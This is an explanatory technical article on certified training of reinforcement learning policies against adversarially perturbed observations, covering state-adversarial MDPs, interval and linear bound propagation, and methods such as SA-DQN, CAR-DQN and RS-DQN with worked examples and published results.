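# Certified training of reinforcement learning policies against perturbed observations

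## Policies, perturbed observations and how network outputs are bounded

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. In current systems a neural network usually makes the choice. A tiny change in a neural network's input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change its output completely, and agents that use these networks have the same weakness. Certified training is one way to address this. It produces a network together with a mathematical proof that input errors up to a stated size cannot change its choice or, where the choice is a number such as a steering angle, cannot move it far. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers and began applying it to agents around 2018.

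In a simple example, a self-driving car has a wall ahead of it. The *state* is the actual situation, here the car's true speed and distance to the wall. The *observation* is the sensors' reading of that state. An *action* is something the car can do, such as braking or driving on. After each action the state changes and the car receives a *reward*, a single number, perhaps +1 for every metre of progress and −100 for hitting the wall. A *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action.

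Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as a crash now. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If braking has an advantage of 5, its expected return is 5 higher than the policy's average in that state.

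Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort learning algorithms into value-based ones, which estimate Q-values and do best with a list of discrete actions, and policy-based ones, which adjust the policy directly and cope with continuous actions. Three algorithms recur in the work on certified training:

- **DQN** (deep Q-network) trains a network that outputs one Q-value per available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Each update pulls a Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state.
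- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) trains a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, for a robot usually a bell curve whose centre the network computes. Updates make actions with a positive advantage more probable, and a limit on the size of each update keeps the learning stable.
- **DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two networks side by side. One outputs a single continuous action with no randomness in it, the other estimates that action's Q-value, and the first network's weights move in whatever direction raises the estimate.

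### What the adversary may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, built robust versions of all three. Their opening illustration is a car that locates itself by GPS, plans a route from the faulty coordinates and drives into a wall. In their threat model the true state is s, and the agent receives some other observation ŝ, which may lie anywhere in the set

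B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

The adversary can report any observation ŝ inside a box around the true state s, and the *perturbation budget* ε sets the size of the box. The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment moves on from s under its usual dynamics, and the adversary has the full budget again at the next step. For example, the adversary can change the reported distance to a wall but not the wall's position. Zhang and colleagues formalise this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In the standard model of imperfect sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP picks the worst error at each step. The SA-MDP also covers ordinary sensor noise, as long as the noise stays inside the box.

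In the experiments, an ordinary DQN agent scored 21 in the video game Pong, the best possible score. When an attacker could shift each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel, the same agent scored −21, the worst possible.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) both list other meanings of "robust" in this literature. In robustness to changed dynamics, the agent sees the true state but the physics differs from training, for example because the robot is heavier. In robustness to changed actions, the agent's chosen action is not the one carried out, as when a car correctly decides to brake hard but its brakes apply a different force. Other work perturbs the rewards. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with what the agent learns from, so the policy itself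 comes out wrong, whereas perturbed observations cause errors in a policy that is already trained. Guarantees do not carry over between these settings, so a car guaranteed to brake under any sensor error within ε may still slide into a wall on ice.

The box also includes only a narrow range of sensor errors. A two-degree camera tilt changes many pixels by far more than 1/255, so no certificate for the box covers it. The 2023 paper cites Ezgi Korkmaz's finding that policies trained against attackers could remain sensitive to perturbations that do not depend on the policy.

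### Attack and certificate

The car's decision is safe at a given moment if no point in the box makes the policy choose a different action. An attack searches for such a point. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it. If PGD finds a point that changes the action, anyone can check the failure, but a failure may exist even if PGD finds none. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from handwritten digits. PGD ran for 200 iterations from 10 random starting points against an image of an eight, with a budget of 0.1, and the image was still classified as an eight. Exhaustive search of the same box found an image that was classified as a two.

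A certificate is a proof that no observation in the perturbation box changes the policy's action, so it covers every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. The lack of a certificate does not show that some perturbation changes the action, because the proof method may be too weak. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

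Agents with the same score under attack can have very different certification results. Zhang and colleagues trained two robust DQN agents on Pong using different methods, and both kept the perfect score of 21 under PGD attack. The *action certification rate*, the share of steps with a certified action, was 0% for one agent and 100% for the other.

Computing exact output bounds is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise), so the time needed can grow very rapidly with network size. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons. Exact solvers have improved a good deal since, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit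 and Hoos, 2026) still describes the harder cases as often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. Practical certificates therefore rely on *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, though these may be wider than the exact ones.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Let the car's observation be two numbers on some convenient scale, the distance to the wall s₁ = 1.0 and the speed s₂ = 0.5. Action A is to brake and action B to drive on. The policy is a tiny DQN-style network with two hidden units:

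h₁ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂), h₂ = ReLU(s₁ + s₂), Q_A = h₂, Q_B = 2·h₁.

Here h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.5, so Q_A = 1.5 and Q_B = 1.0, and the car brakes. Each reading may now be off by up to ε = 0.1.

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) gives every quantity in the network a lower and an upper limit and pushes these through layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W, Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. The new centre is Wμ + b, where b is the layer's constant term, and the new radius is |W|r, with every weight replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU is even simpler, since it never decreases: apply it to both ends. In the example s₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and s₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. Then s₁ − s₂ has centre 0.5 and radius 0.2, so h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7], and h₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7]. That puts Q_A in [1.3, 1.7] and Q_B in [0.6, 1.4]. The intervals overlap. The most that IBP can promise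 is

Q_A − Q_B ≥ 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1,

which leaves open that the car drives on. There is no certificate.

The car is in fact safe. Q_A reaches 1.3 only when s₁ = 0.9, and Q_B reaches 1.4 only when s₁ = 1.1, and one observation cannot have both. The remedy is to keep the formula instead of the numbers. Both hidden units receive positive inputs everywhere in the box, so both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged, and

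Q_A − Q_B = (s₁ + s₂) − 2(s₁ − s₂) = −s₁ + 3·s₂.

The smallest value over the box is −1.1 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is positive, so no error within the budget stops the car from braking. In the worst case, as a driver would expect, the wall looks further away and the car seems slower than they are.

For a general ε, IBP guarantees a margin of 0.5 − 6ε and the linear form a margin of 0.5 − 4ε. IBP therefore certifies budgets below about 0.083, and the linear form certifies budgets below 0.125. The linear form's limit is exact. At ε = 0.15, for example, the observation (1.15, 0.35) gives Q_A = 1.5 and Q_B = 1.6, so the car drives on. For budgets between 0.083 and 0.125, the policy is safe but IBP cannot certify it.

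In a real network, some ReLUs have inputs that may be positive or negative within the box, so no single linear formula is exact. In the toy network this happens at ε = 0.3, where the input z of h₁ runs from −0.1 to 1.1. *Linear relaxation* bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. Here it is (1.1/1.2)·(z + 0.1), which gives 0.09 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. The lower line is either z or 0, and CROWN, the method in the 2018 paper on general activation functions, picks whichever leaves less error for each neuron. CROWN then works backwards from the output. At each layer it substitutes the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative, until the whole network has become one linear function of the observation. The minimum of this function over the box can be computed directly as its value at the centre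 minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which in the toy case is 0.5 − ε(1 + 3).

The difference between the methods grows with depth. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) traces the looseness of intervals to the dependencies they ignore, and points out that each layer inflates the excess from the layer before. But an IBP bound takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For a network of L layers with n neurons each, full CROWN takes roughly L·n times as much computation as one pass, because it repeats the backward substitution for every neuron. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise, CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and the backward pass only for the output. Its extra computation grows with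 the number of outputs, which in a DQN is only the number of actions.

### Putting the bound into the loss

A network trained in the ordinary way is usually hard to certify with a practical amount of computation. Certified training changes the network so that it is easier to certify. Adversarial training, which is better known, attacks the network during training and trains it to resist those attacks, so it reduces a lower bound on the worst-case error. Certified training reduces an upper bound, which the worst-case error cannot exceed.

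Gowal and colleagues do this for classifiers with a loss in two parts:

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ(ε), y).

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, z is the network's ordinary outputs and y is the correct class. The vector ẑ(ε) holds the worst-case outputs the bounds allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary classifier training, then slowly raises ε and lowers κ, to one half in the reported runs. The method does badly if ε isn't raised gradually, because an untrained network's intervals are so wide that the loss gives no useful direction for training.

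*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes one approach for Q-networks, which widens the gap between the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value and the upper bounds on the Q-values of all other actions. Unlike a classifier, which has a correct label for each image, an agent has only the action its own policy prefers as a reference. Certification therefore shows that the perturbation does not change the agent's action, but that action may still be poor.

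The toy network can become provable without changing its decisions near the observation (1.0, 0.5). If we replace it with Q_A = 3·ReLU(s₂) and Q_B = ReLU(s₁), the margin there is still −s₁ + 3·s₂. But IBP now guarantees a margin of 3(0.5 − ε) − (1.0 + ε) = 0.5 − 4ε, which is exact because the two outputs no longer share an input. Training on the bound favors changes like this, and trained networks do end up with tight intervals. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues could not rule out an error on 8.21% of the test images using intervals alone. An exact solver, which needs far more computation, reduced that only to 8.05%.

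A network adapts to the particular bound used to train it. The 2019 CROWN-IBP paper checked IBP-trained networks with CROWN, which is normally the tighter method. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verified error rose from 10.68% with IBP to 65.26% with CROWN. A policy's certification rate therefore depends on the verification method as well as on the policy.

Training with tighter bounds mostly does not give better results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations. They could certify 86.8% of the test images after training with intervals, the loosest relaxation, and 70.2% after training with CROWN. They prove that a strictly tighter relaxation would never do worse if the optimiser were perfect, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. Their evidence points to two causes. With some tight relaxations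 the loss jumps when the weights change slightly, and with others it is so sensitive to the weights that gradient steps go wrong. Later work has tried to fix this, for instance by smoothing the loss, as in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), researchers still mostly train with intervals, while the leading verifiers check the finished network using linear bounds and split the hard cases into smaller ones.

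Certified training lowers ordinary performance. Gowal and colleagues applied it to a reduced version of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the same budget of 1/255 that ruined the Pong agent. The error on clean images rose from 48.84% to 84.04%, and the verified error was 93.87%. Methods have improved since that 2018 result, but Kaulen and colleagues still find certified classifiers far worse on clean data than ordinary ones. After tuning every method equally, they judge the advances of recent years much smaller than the original papers claimed, especially at larger budgets. An Atari agent has far fewer actions to separate than ImageNet has classes, which is one reason to hope for a smaller loss in reinforcement learning.

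### Two test beds

Most experiments with agents use one of two families of tasks. In Atari games, the discrete case, the observation is a stack of screen images, the actions are joystick moves, and the return is the score. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner for 6 million frames each, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 and ε = 1/255. The 2023 paper on observation perturbations reports that earlier methods struggled at budgets above 5/255.

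The continuous-control tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its simulated robots hop, walk or reach for a target, the observation is a list of positions and velocities, and the action is a set of forces at the joints. The two-legged Walker2d has 17 numbers in its state, the four-legged Ant 111 and the Humanoid 376. Experimenters apply the budget to normalised states, so ε = 0.05 is roughly a twentieth of each coordinate's typical variation. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.075 on Hopper and Humanoid for PPO agents. For DDPG agents they used up to 0.2 on Ant and 1.5 on Reacher, a simple arm, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the task. On Hopper, an ordinary PPO agent had a return of about 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest of their five attacks.

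The two families also differ in what a certificate proves. In a game, it proves that the chosen move stays the same. In MuJoCo, a joint force almost always shifts a little when the observation does, so the certificate only limits how far the action can move, not how much that shift can reduce the return. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce agents of very different quality, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 PPO agents per task to compare the spread, and for DDPG reported the median agent of 11.

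## The state-adversarial decision process and when a best robust policy exists

An observation error can affect the reward over the rest of a run, because the changed action leads to a different state, where the adversary can interfere again. The SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues models the whole run. It has the parts of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, rewards R(s, a, s′), probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ. It adds the perturbation set B(s), which in the theory can be any set of states, not only the ε-box used in the experiments.

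The adversary is a function ν that maps each state s to one observation ν(s) in B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic, stays the same over time and depends only on the current state.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own. The states are the same, the adversary's "action" is its choice of observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent has become part of the adversary's environment. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal rule that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so a worst adversary exists, and it gains nothing from memory or randomness. The value it leaves the agent, Ṽ(s), satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value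 of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·Ṽ(s′)].

The policy reads the false observation ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s.

The equation can be solved by starting from any guess for Ṽ, such as 0 everywhere, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the result as the next guess. This works because each round is a contraction. The right-hand side depends on the guess only through γ·Ṽ(s′), so if two guesses differ by at most d in any state, this term differs by at most γd. Averaging over actions and next states cannot enlarge the difference, and neither can taking the minimum, since if every option shifts by at most γd, so does the smallest. The guesses therefore differ by at most γd after one round, and repeated rounds converge to the same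 answer from any start. At γ = 0.99, the error falls by a factor of 100 in 459 rounds.

Calculating the worst adversary requires a list of all states and the transition probabilities, which nobody has for Atari or MuJoCo. In those environments, researchers approximate the worst adversary by training one with reinforcement learning, but the trained adversary may be weaker.

### Three states and no best policy

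Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the policy that does best against its own worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that such a policy may not exist. Three states form a ring. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves to the next, with state 3 leading back to state 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or state 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state as any other.

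Without an adversary, the best policy moves on in state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. The adversary can reduce this to 0. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the adversary shows it state 1, so the agent moves on and earns nothing.

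An agent that flips a coin at every step ignores its observations, so the adversary can't influence it. It earns half a point per step on average, which gives it a value of 50 from every state. Of the eight deterministic policies that depend only on the current observation, six stay for some observations and move for others. The adversary can always trigger the wrong action in these six, so their value is 0. Of the remaining two, one always stays and the other always moves.

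| Policy (against its worst adversary) | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

No deterministic policy reaches 50 in all three states, so randomness can help here, which it never does in an ordinary MDP. An agent that stays with probability 0.9, whatever it sees, does better than the coin in every state. Raising the probability to 0.99 improves states 2 and 3 further but makes state 1 worse.

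A best policy would have to earn at least as much as every other policy from every state, and no policy does. To match "always stay" from state 2, it must earn 100, which requires a reward at every step, so it must stay with certainty whenever the true state is 2. The adversary can show state 2 as any of the three states, so the policy must stay with certainty after every observation. The only such policy is "always stay", which earns 0 from state 1, while the coin flip earns 50 from there.

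The theorem rules out a policy that is best from every state. If the starting state is fixed, or drawn from a fixed distribution, a best stationary policy (one that depends only on the current observation) exists when the states and actions are finite, because the attacked return then changes continuously with the policy's probabilities and so has a maximum. Experiments report average returns from such a distribution, so they still have a meaningful target. Training in an SA-MDP is still affected, because a change that helps in one state can hurt in another, whereas in an ordinary MDP an algorithm can improve the policy one state at a time without conflict.

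### How much return a changed action can cost

Without a best policy to aim for, Zhang and colleagues turned to bounding the damage. They measure how much an observation error changes the policy by the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If the agent brakes with probability 0.7 on the true reading and 0.5 on the false one, and otherwise drives on, D is 0.2. Their theorem bounds the loss in every state s:

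For every state s, V(s) − Ṽ(s) is at most α times the largest D between π(· | s′) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s′ and all ŝ in B(s′).

Here V(s) is the value without an adversary. The constant is α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·max|R|, where max|R| is the largest absolute reward.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call this constant incorrect and replace it with

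α = 2·max|R| / (1 − γ)².

The 2020 proof starts from a two-term performance bound by Achiam and colleagues but omits a division by 1 − γ in the first term. Restoring it gives exactly the new constant. With rewards up to 1, the constant rises from 6 to 8 at γ = 0.5 but only from 19,802 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99, so the correction changes little in the usual experiments.

At that size the bound is very weak. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is below 200 only if D is below 0.01. D reaches 0.01 if an observation error raises the probability of braking from 50% to 51%. For a PPO policy with a single Gaussian action, keeping D below 0.01 means the mean can shift by only about 2.5% of the standard deviation. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, D would have to stay below 0.0005. In the three-state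 example, the best ordinary policy has D = 1, so the bound allows a loss of 20,000, while the true loss is 100.

Andam and colleagues also replace the largest distance over all states with the average over the states that the unattacked policy visits, giving later steps less weight. This helps with a DQN agent, which always takes its top action, so D at any state is either 0 or 1. The original bound becomes useless if a perturbation can change the action at even one state. The new bound is still useful if the agent has certificates for more than 99% of its discounted steps, but at 98% it is 400, twice the largest possible loss.

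The theorem has been more influential as a motivation for training methods than as a guarantee. It says that the loss under attack is at most a constant times D, which suggests that reducing D should help, and the penalties in SA-DQN, SA-DDPG and SA-PPO are based on this idea. But the bound only compares a policy's performance under attack with its own performance without attack. The coin flip, for example, has D = 0 and loses nothing under attack, but it earns only half of the possible reward.

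### Assuming that small errors never change the best action

The three-state example depends on the adversary being able to make a state look like one with a different best action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the adversary can't do this. Let Q* be the Q-values of the best ordinary policy. The paper's *consistency assumption* is that for every state s, all states in B(s) have the same best action under Q* as s.

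Given the assumption, a best robust policy exists, and it is the ordinary best policy. An agent that takes the best action for what it sees also takes the best action for the true state, so the adversary cannot affect it. No policy can do better under attack than the best policy does when there is no attack. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance.

They also write down the equation that a best robust policy would satisfy in general:

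Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, b(ŝ′)) ].

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and b(ŝ′) is the action with the highest Q-value at the false observation ŝ′. Unlike the equation for a fixed policy, this one is not a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can change which action has the highest Q-value and make the value jump. Under the consistency assumption, Q* solves the equation. In environments whose rewards and transitions vary smoothly, applying the equation repeatedly gives values close to Q*, with a remaining error proportional to ε/(1 − γ).

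Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. If every state shares its best action with all states within distance ε, then any two states connected by a chain of steps no longer than ε also share it. In a state space without gaps, one action would have to be best everywhere. The assumption can therefore hold in an interesting task only if gaps wider than ε separate states with different best actions. Atari at a budget of 1/255 may come close to this, because an object that moves on the screen changes some pixels by far more than 1/255. A robot's joint angles or a car's distance from a wall vary continuously, so the assumption must fail somewhere in those tasks.

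Li and colleagues answer that the assumption fails in only a few states. They prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of a tie between two best actions or of a jump in Q*. They argue that in complicated tasks these states fill a volume of roughly ε^d, where d is the number of coordinates in the state. That estimate is right if ties occur at isolated points. But wherever Q* is continuous, a surface of ties separates regions with different best actions, such as braking and driving on. The states within ε of a surface fill a volume proportional to ε, whatever d is, and this volume can be large when d is large. For example, if the best action depended on whether the summed brightness of an 84 × 84 image was above its midpoint, about three quarters of all images with random pixels would lie within 1/255 of the boundary. Game screens are nothing like random pixels, so this example does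 not show that Atari violates the assumption, but it does show that the volume argument cannot establish that Atari satisfies it.

When two actions have nearly equal value, choosing the wrong one loses little. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance, the best action at an observation within ε of the true state is at most 2Lε worse than the best action at the true state. The ordinary best policy therefore loses at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) over a discounted run, whatever the adversary does. This bound is weaker than a guarantee of no loss, but it needs no consistency assumption.

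Jumps in Q* are more dangerous. In the car example, with a reward of 1 per metre and −100 for a crash, the ordinary best policy drives on until the last metre at which braking still works. If a sensor error can add one metre to the reading, the car brakes a metre too late and crashes. A policy that brakes a metre early earns 1 less without an attack but avoids the loss of 100 under attack. Only a few states lie next to this jump, but the ordinary best policy reaches them on every run. In tasks of this kind, the best robust policy differs from the ordinary one and earns less when there is no attack.

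A year later Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the formulation in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They restrict the adversary to observations with the same best action as the true state, rather than assuming that the task has the property. They argue that the difference from the SA-MDP is negligible, again because the exceptional states are few. The same doubts apply, since a real attacker has no reason to avoid those states, such as the last metre in the car example.

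### CAR-DQN: training on the largest error

An ordinary DQN agent aims at the ordinary best policy, yet it falls to the lowest possible score in Pong under a tiny attack. This is surprising if that policy is already robust. Li and colleagues trace the failure to how DQN measures its error. Training reduces the average *Bellman error*, which is the gap between Q(s, a) and the target that each DQN update pulls it towards.

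A small average error still allows rare, large errors. Suppose the states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and a network picks the right action everywhere except in one sliver of width 0.00001 in every stretch of 0.01. It is wrong in only 0.1% of states and plays almost perfectly without an attacker. But every state has a sliver within 0.01, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by that much can cause the wrong action everywhere. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any finite power average of the error. If the largest error anywhere (the infinity norm) is small, a network can choose wrongly only where two actions are almost tied.

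CAR-DQN, short for Consistent Adversarial Robust Deep Q-network, is their attempt to train on this largest error. For a stored step with state s, action a and target y, the loss is

ℓ = max over ŝ in B(s) of |y − Q(ŝ, a)|.

The target comes from the true state because the environment never transitions from ŝ and so provides no data about it. In a smooth environment, this substitution changes the objective by at most a constant times ε. The method then combines the steps in a batch with weights proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). As λ approaches 0, only the worst step counts, and as λ grows, the weights become equal.

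Either PGD or interval bounds can be used to approximate the maximum over the box. In the toy network for the braking car, interval bounds put the Q-value of braking between 1.3 and 1.7. If the target is 1.5, the ordinary error is 0 but the CAR-DQN loss is 0.2, and training can reduce it only by narrowing the interval. Minimizing this loss trains the network both to perform well and to be certifiable, so there is no separate penalty weight to tune.

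Li and colleagues started from an ordinary DQN agent and trained it for another 4.5 million steps on each of the four Atari games, raising ε to 1/255 over the first 4 million. RoadRunner, the hardest of the four, separates the methods most clearly:

| Agent on RoadRunner | Clean return | Return under PGD | Steps certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN, trained with bounds | 46,372 | 44,960 | 81.9% |
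| CAR-DQN, trained with PGD | 49,700 | 43,286 | 0% |
| CAR-DQN, interval bounds, λ = 1 | 49,500 | 48,230 | 94.7% |
| CAR-DQN, interval bounds, λ = 0 | 25,160 | 24,540 | 0.7% |
| CAR-DQN, interval bounds, plain average | 40,890 | 36,760 | 94.0% |

The advantage over SA-DQN under attack is about 3,300 points, but the standard errors on the two averages are 1,152 and 1,648, so the result is suggestive, not decisive. On Pong, all the robust agents reach the perfect score of 21. On BankHeist, CAR-DQN with interval bounds scores 1,348 under PGD, compared with 1,232 for SA-DQN, but SA-DQN has slightly more certified steps (99.1% against 97.4%). CAR-DQN took about 14 hours to train, and SA-DQN took 27.

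Li and colleagues cite a comparison of norms as support for their theory. Training on the average error or the average squared error left agents with a score of −21 in Pong under PGD, while CAR-DQN kept 21. But CAR-DQN differs from these agents both in taking the worst observation in each box and in giving more weight to the worst steps in a batch. The table's λ rows show these effects separately. With a plain average over steps, the agent still certifies 94% of steps and keeps most of its return, so most of the robustness comes from the worst case within each box. When only the worst step in a batch counts, which is closest to the theory, the return on RoadRunner falls by half. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor use of samples, and that version did well on the other three games.

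During training, the clean and attacked returns of CAR-DQN rise together in all four games. This fits the claim that robustness does not reduce clean return in these games, but the evidence covers only one small perturbation budget, and the two attacks, ten-step PGD and the simpler MinBest, are designed only to change the current action. The 2025 paper extends the method to PPO, as CAR-PPO, and adds experiments on MuJoCo's continuous tasks, but its theory still assumes a finite set of actions.

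### Policies with memory, and the game against the attacker

The non-existence theorem concerns policies that use only the current observation, and Zhang and colleagues suggested trying policies with memory. In their example, an agent that knows it starts in state 1 and can count its steps earns 100 by moving once and then staying forever, whatever it observes. The best policy without memory earns about 61 from the same start.

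*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker sees it and plays its best response. The best defence is the policy with the highest return against that response. The paper turns this into a game in which the two sides take turns within each time step. The attacker knows the true state, while the agent knows only what it has observed. When the attacker aims only to minimise the agent's return, the best defence is the agent's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Because the agent never sees the true state, its best policy generally depends on the whole history of observations, and so does the attacker's best response.

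McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can compute an optimal attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time, but that computing an optimal defence is NP-hard, even approximately and even when both sides use only the current observation. Against a single known attack, the agent already faces a partially observable decision process, which is hard to solve. The difficulty comes from the perturbed observations. If the attacker can change only states, actions and rewards in a fully observed task, the agent can compute its best defence efficiently in many settings.

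The demonstration uses a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent has 20 steps to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. It earns 1 for each step on which it reaches or remains at the goal, and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The best ordinary policy earns 3 without an attack. The attacker can change observations only in the top right and bottom left parts of the grid, and uses this to lure the agent into lava and reduce the return to −100. The defensive policy takes a route between these two areas and earns 3 even under the strongest attack. In this grid the safe route is as short as the ordinary policy's route, and the agent knows where attacks can happen, which it would not under a pixel-level attack on a camera.

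*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) addresses the same question within the SA-MDP. It argues that memory helps because an agent can detect and exploit patterns in a sequence of observations, which no memoryless policy can do. It presents what it describes as the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria between an agent and an adversary that both use the history.

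A more practical way to use the past is to keep a *belief*, the set of true states that are still possible given the observations so far. Suppose a sensor with an error of up to 0.1 measures the distance to a wall as 1.0, so the true distance is between 0.9 and 1.1. The car drives 0.3 forward, so the distance is now between 0.6 and 0.8. The next reading is 0.85, which on its own allows 0.75 to 0.95. Together the two readings leave only 0.75 to 0.8, a quarter of the original width. The adversary can prevent this narrowing by repeating the same error at every step, but then it can no longer choose the most harmful error each time.

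*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), by Sun and Zheng, combines such beliefs with a pessimistic policy, which prepares for the worst of the states that remain possible. It also uses a diffusion model to clean the perturbed observations before the agent acts on them. A certificate for this agent would be harder to obtain than one for a policy that reads a single observation. If the policy reads the last ten observations, the adversary can use its full budget on each, and the proof must hold for all ten errors at once. The car's calculation also relies on knowing exactly how far the car has moved. If a learned model estimates that distance instead, errors in the model can make the narrowed interval wrong.

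## SA-DQN, SA-DDPG and SA-PPO: penalising changes of action

SA-DQN, SA-DDPG and SA-PPO each add one term to the loss of a standard algorithm. This term penalises the changes of action that appear in the return-gap bound. Certified Atari agents already existed when Zhang and colleagues published these methods in 2020, but they were produced by a less direct method.

### Certifying a student network

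In 2018 Mirman, Fischer and Vechev proposed treating the action a DQN prefers as the correct label in a classification problem, so that certified training for classifiers also works for agents. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) built on this idea in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with RS-DQN (robust student DQN), which trains two networks of the same design. The first learns Q-values by the ordinary DQN updates. The second, the student, learns to pick the action the first network ranks highest, and the student plays the game both during and after training. Earlier attempts to train a DQN directly on attacked observations had badly hurt its play. RS-DQN applies the robustness loss only to the student, which keeps that loss out of the Q-value updates.

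The provable version uses interval bounds on the student's outputs to compute a worst-case classification loss over the box. Between frames 500,000 and 4 million, ε grew from 0 to 1/255 and the weight moved from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. Fischer and colleagues then searched, at each state the agent visited, for the largest box in which its action provably stays the same.

| Game | Ordinary DQN, score | Provable student, score | Student's average certified radius, in units of 1/255 |
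|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.08 |

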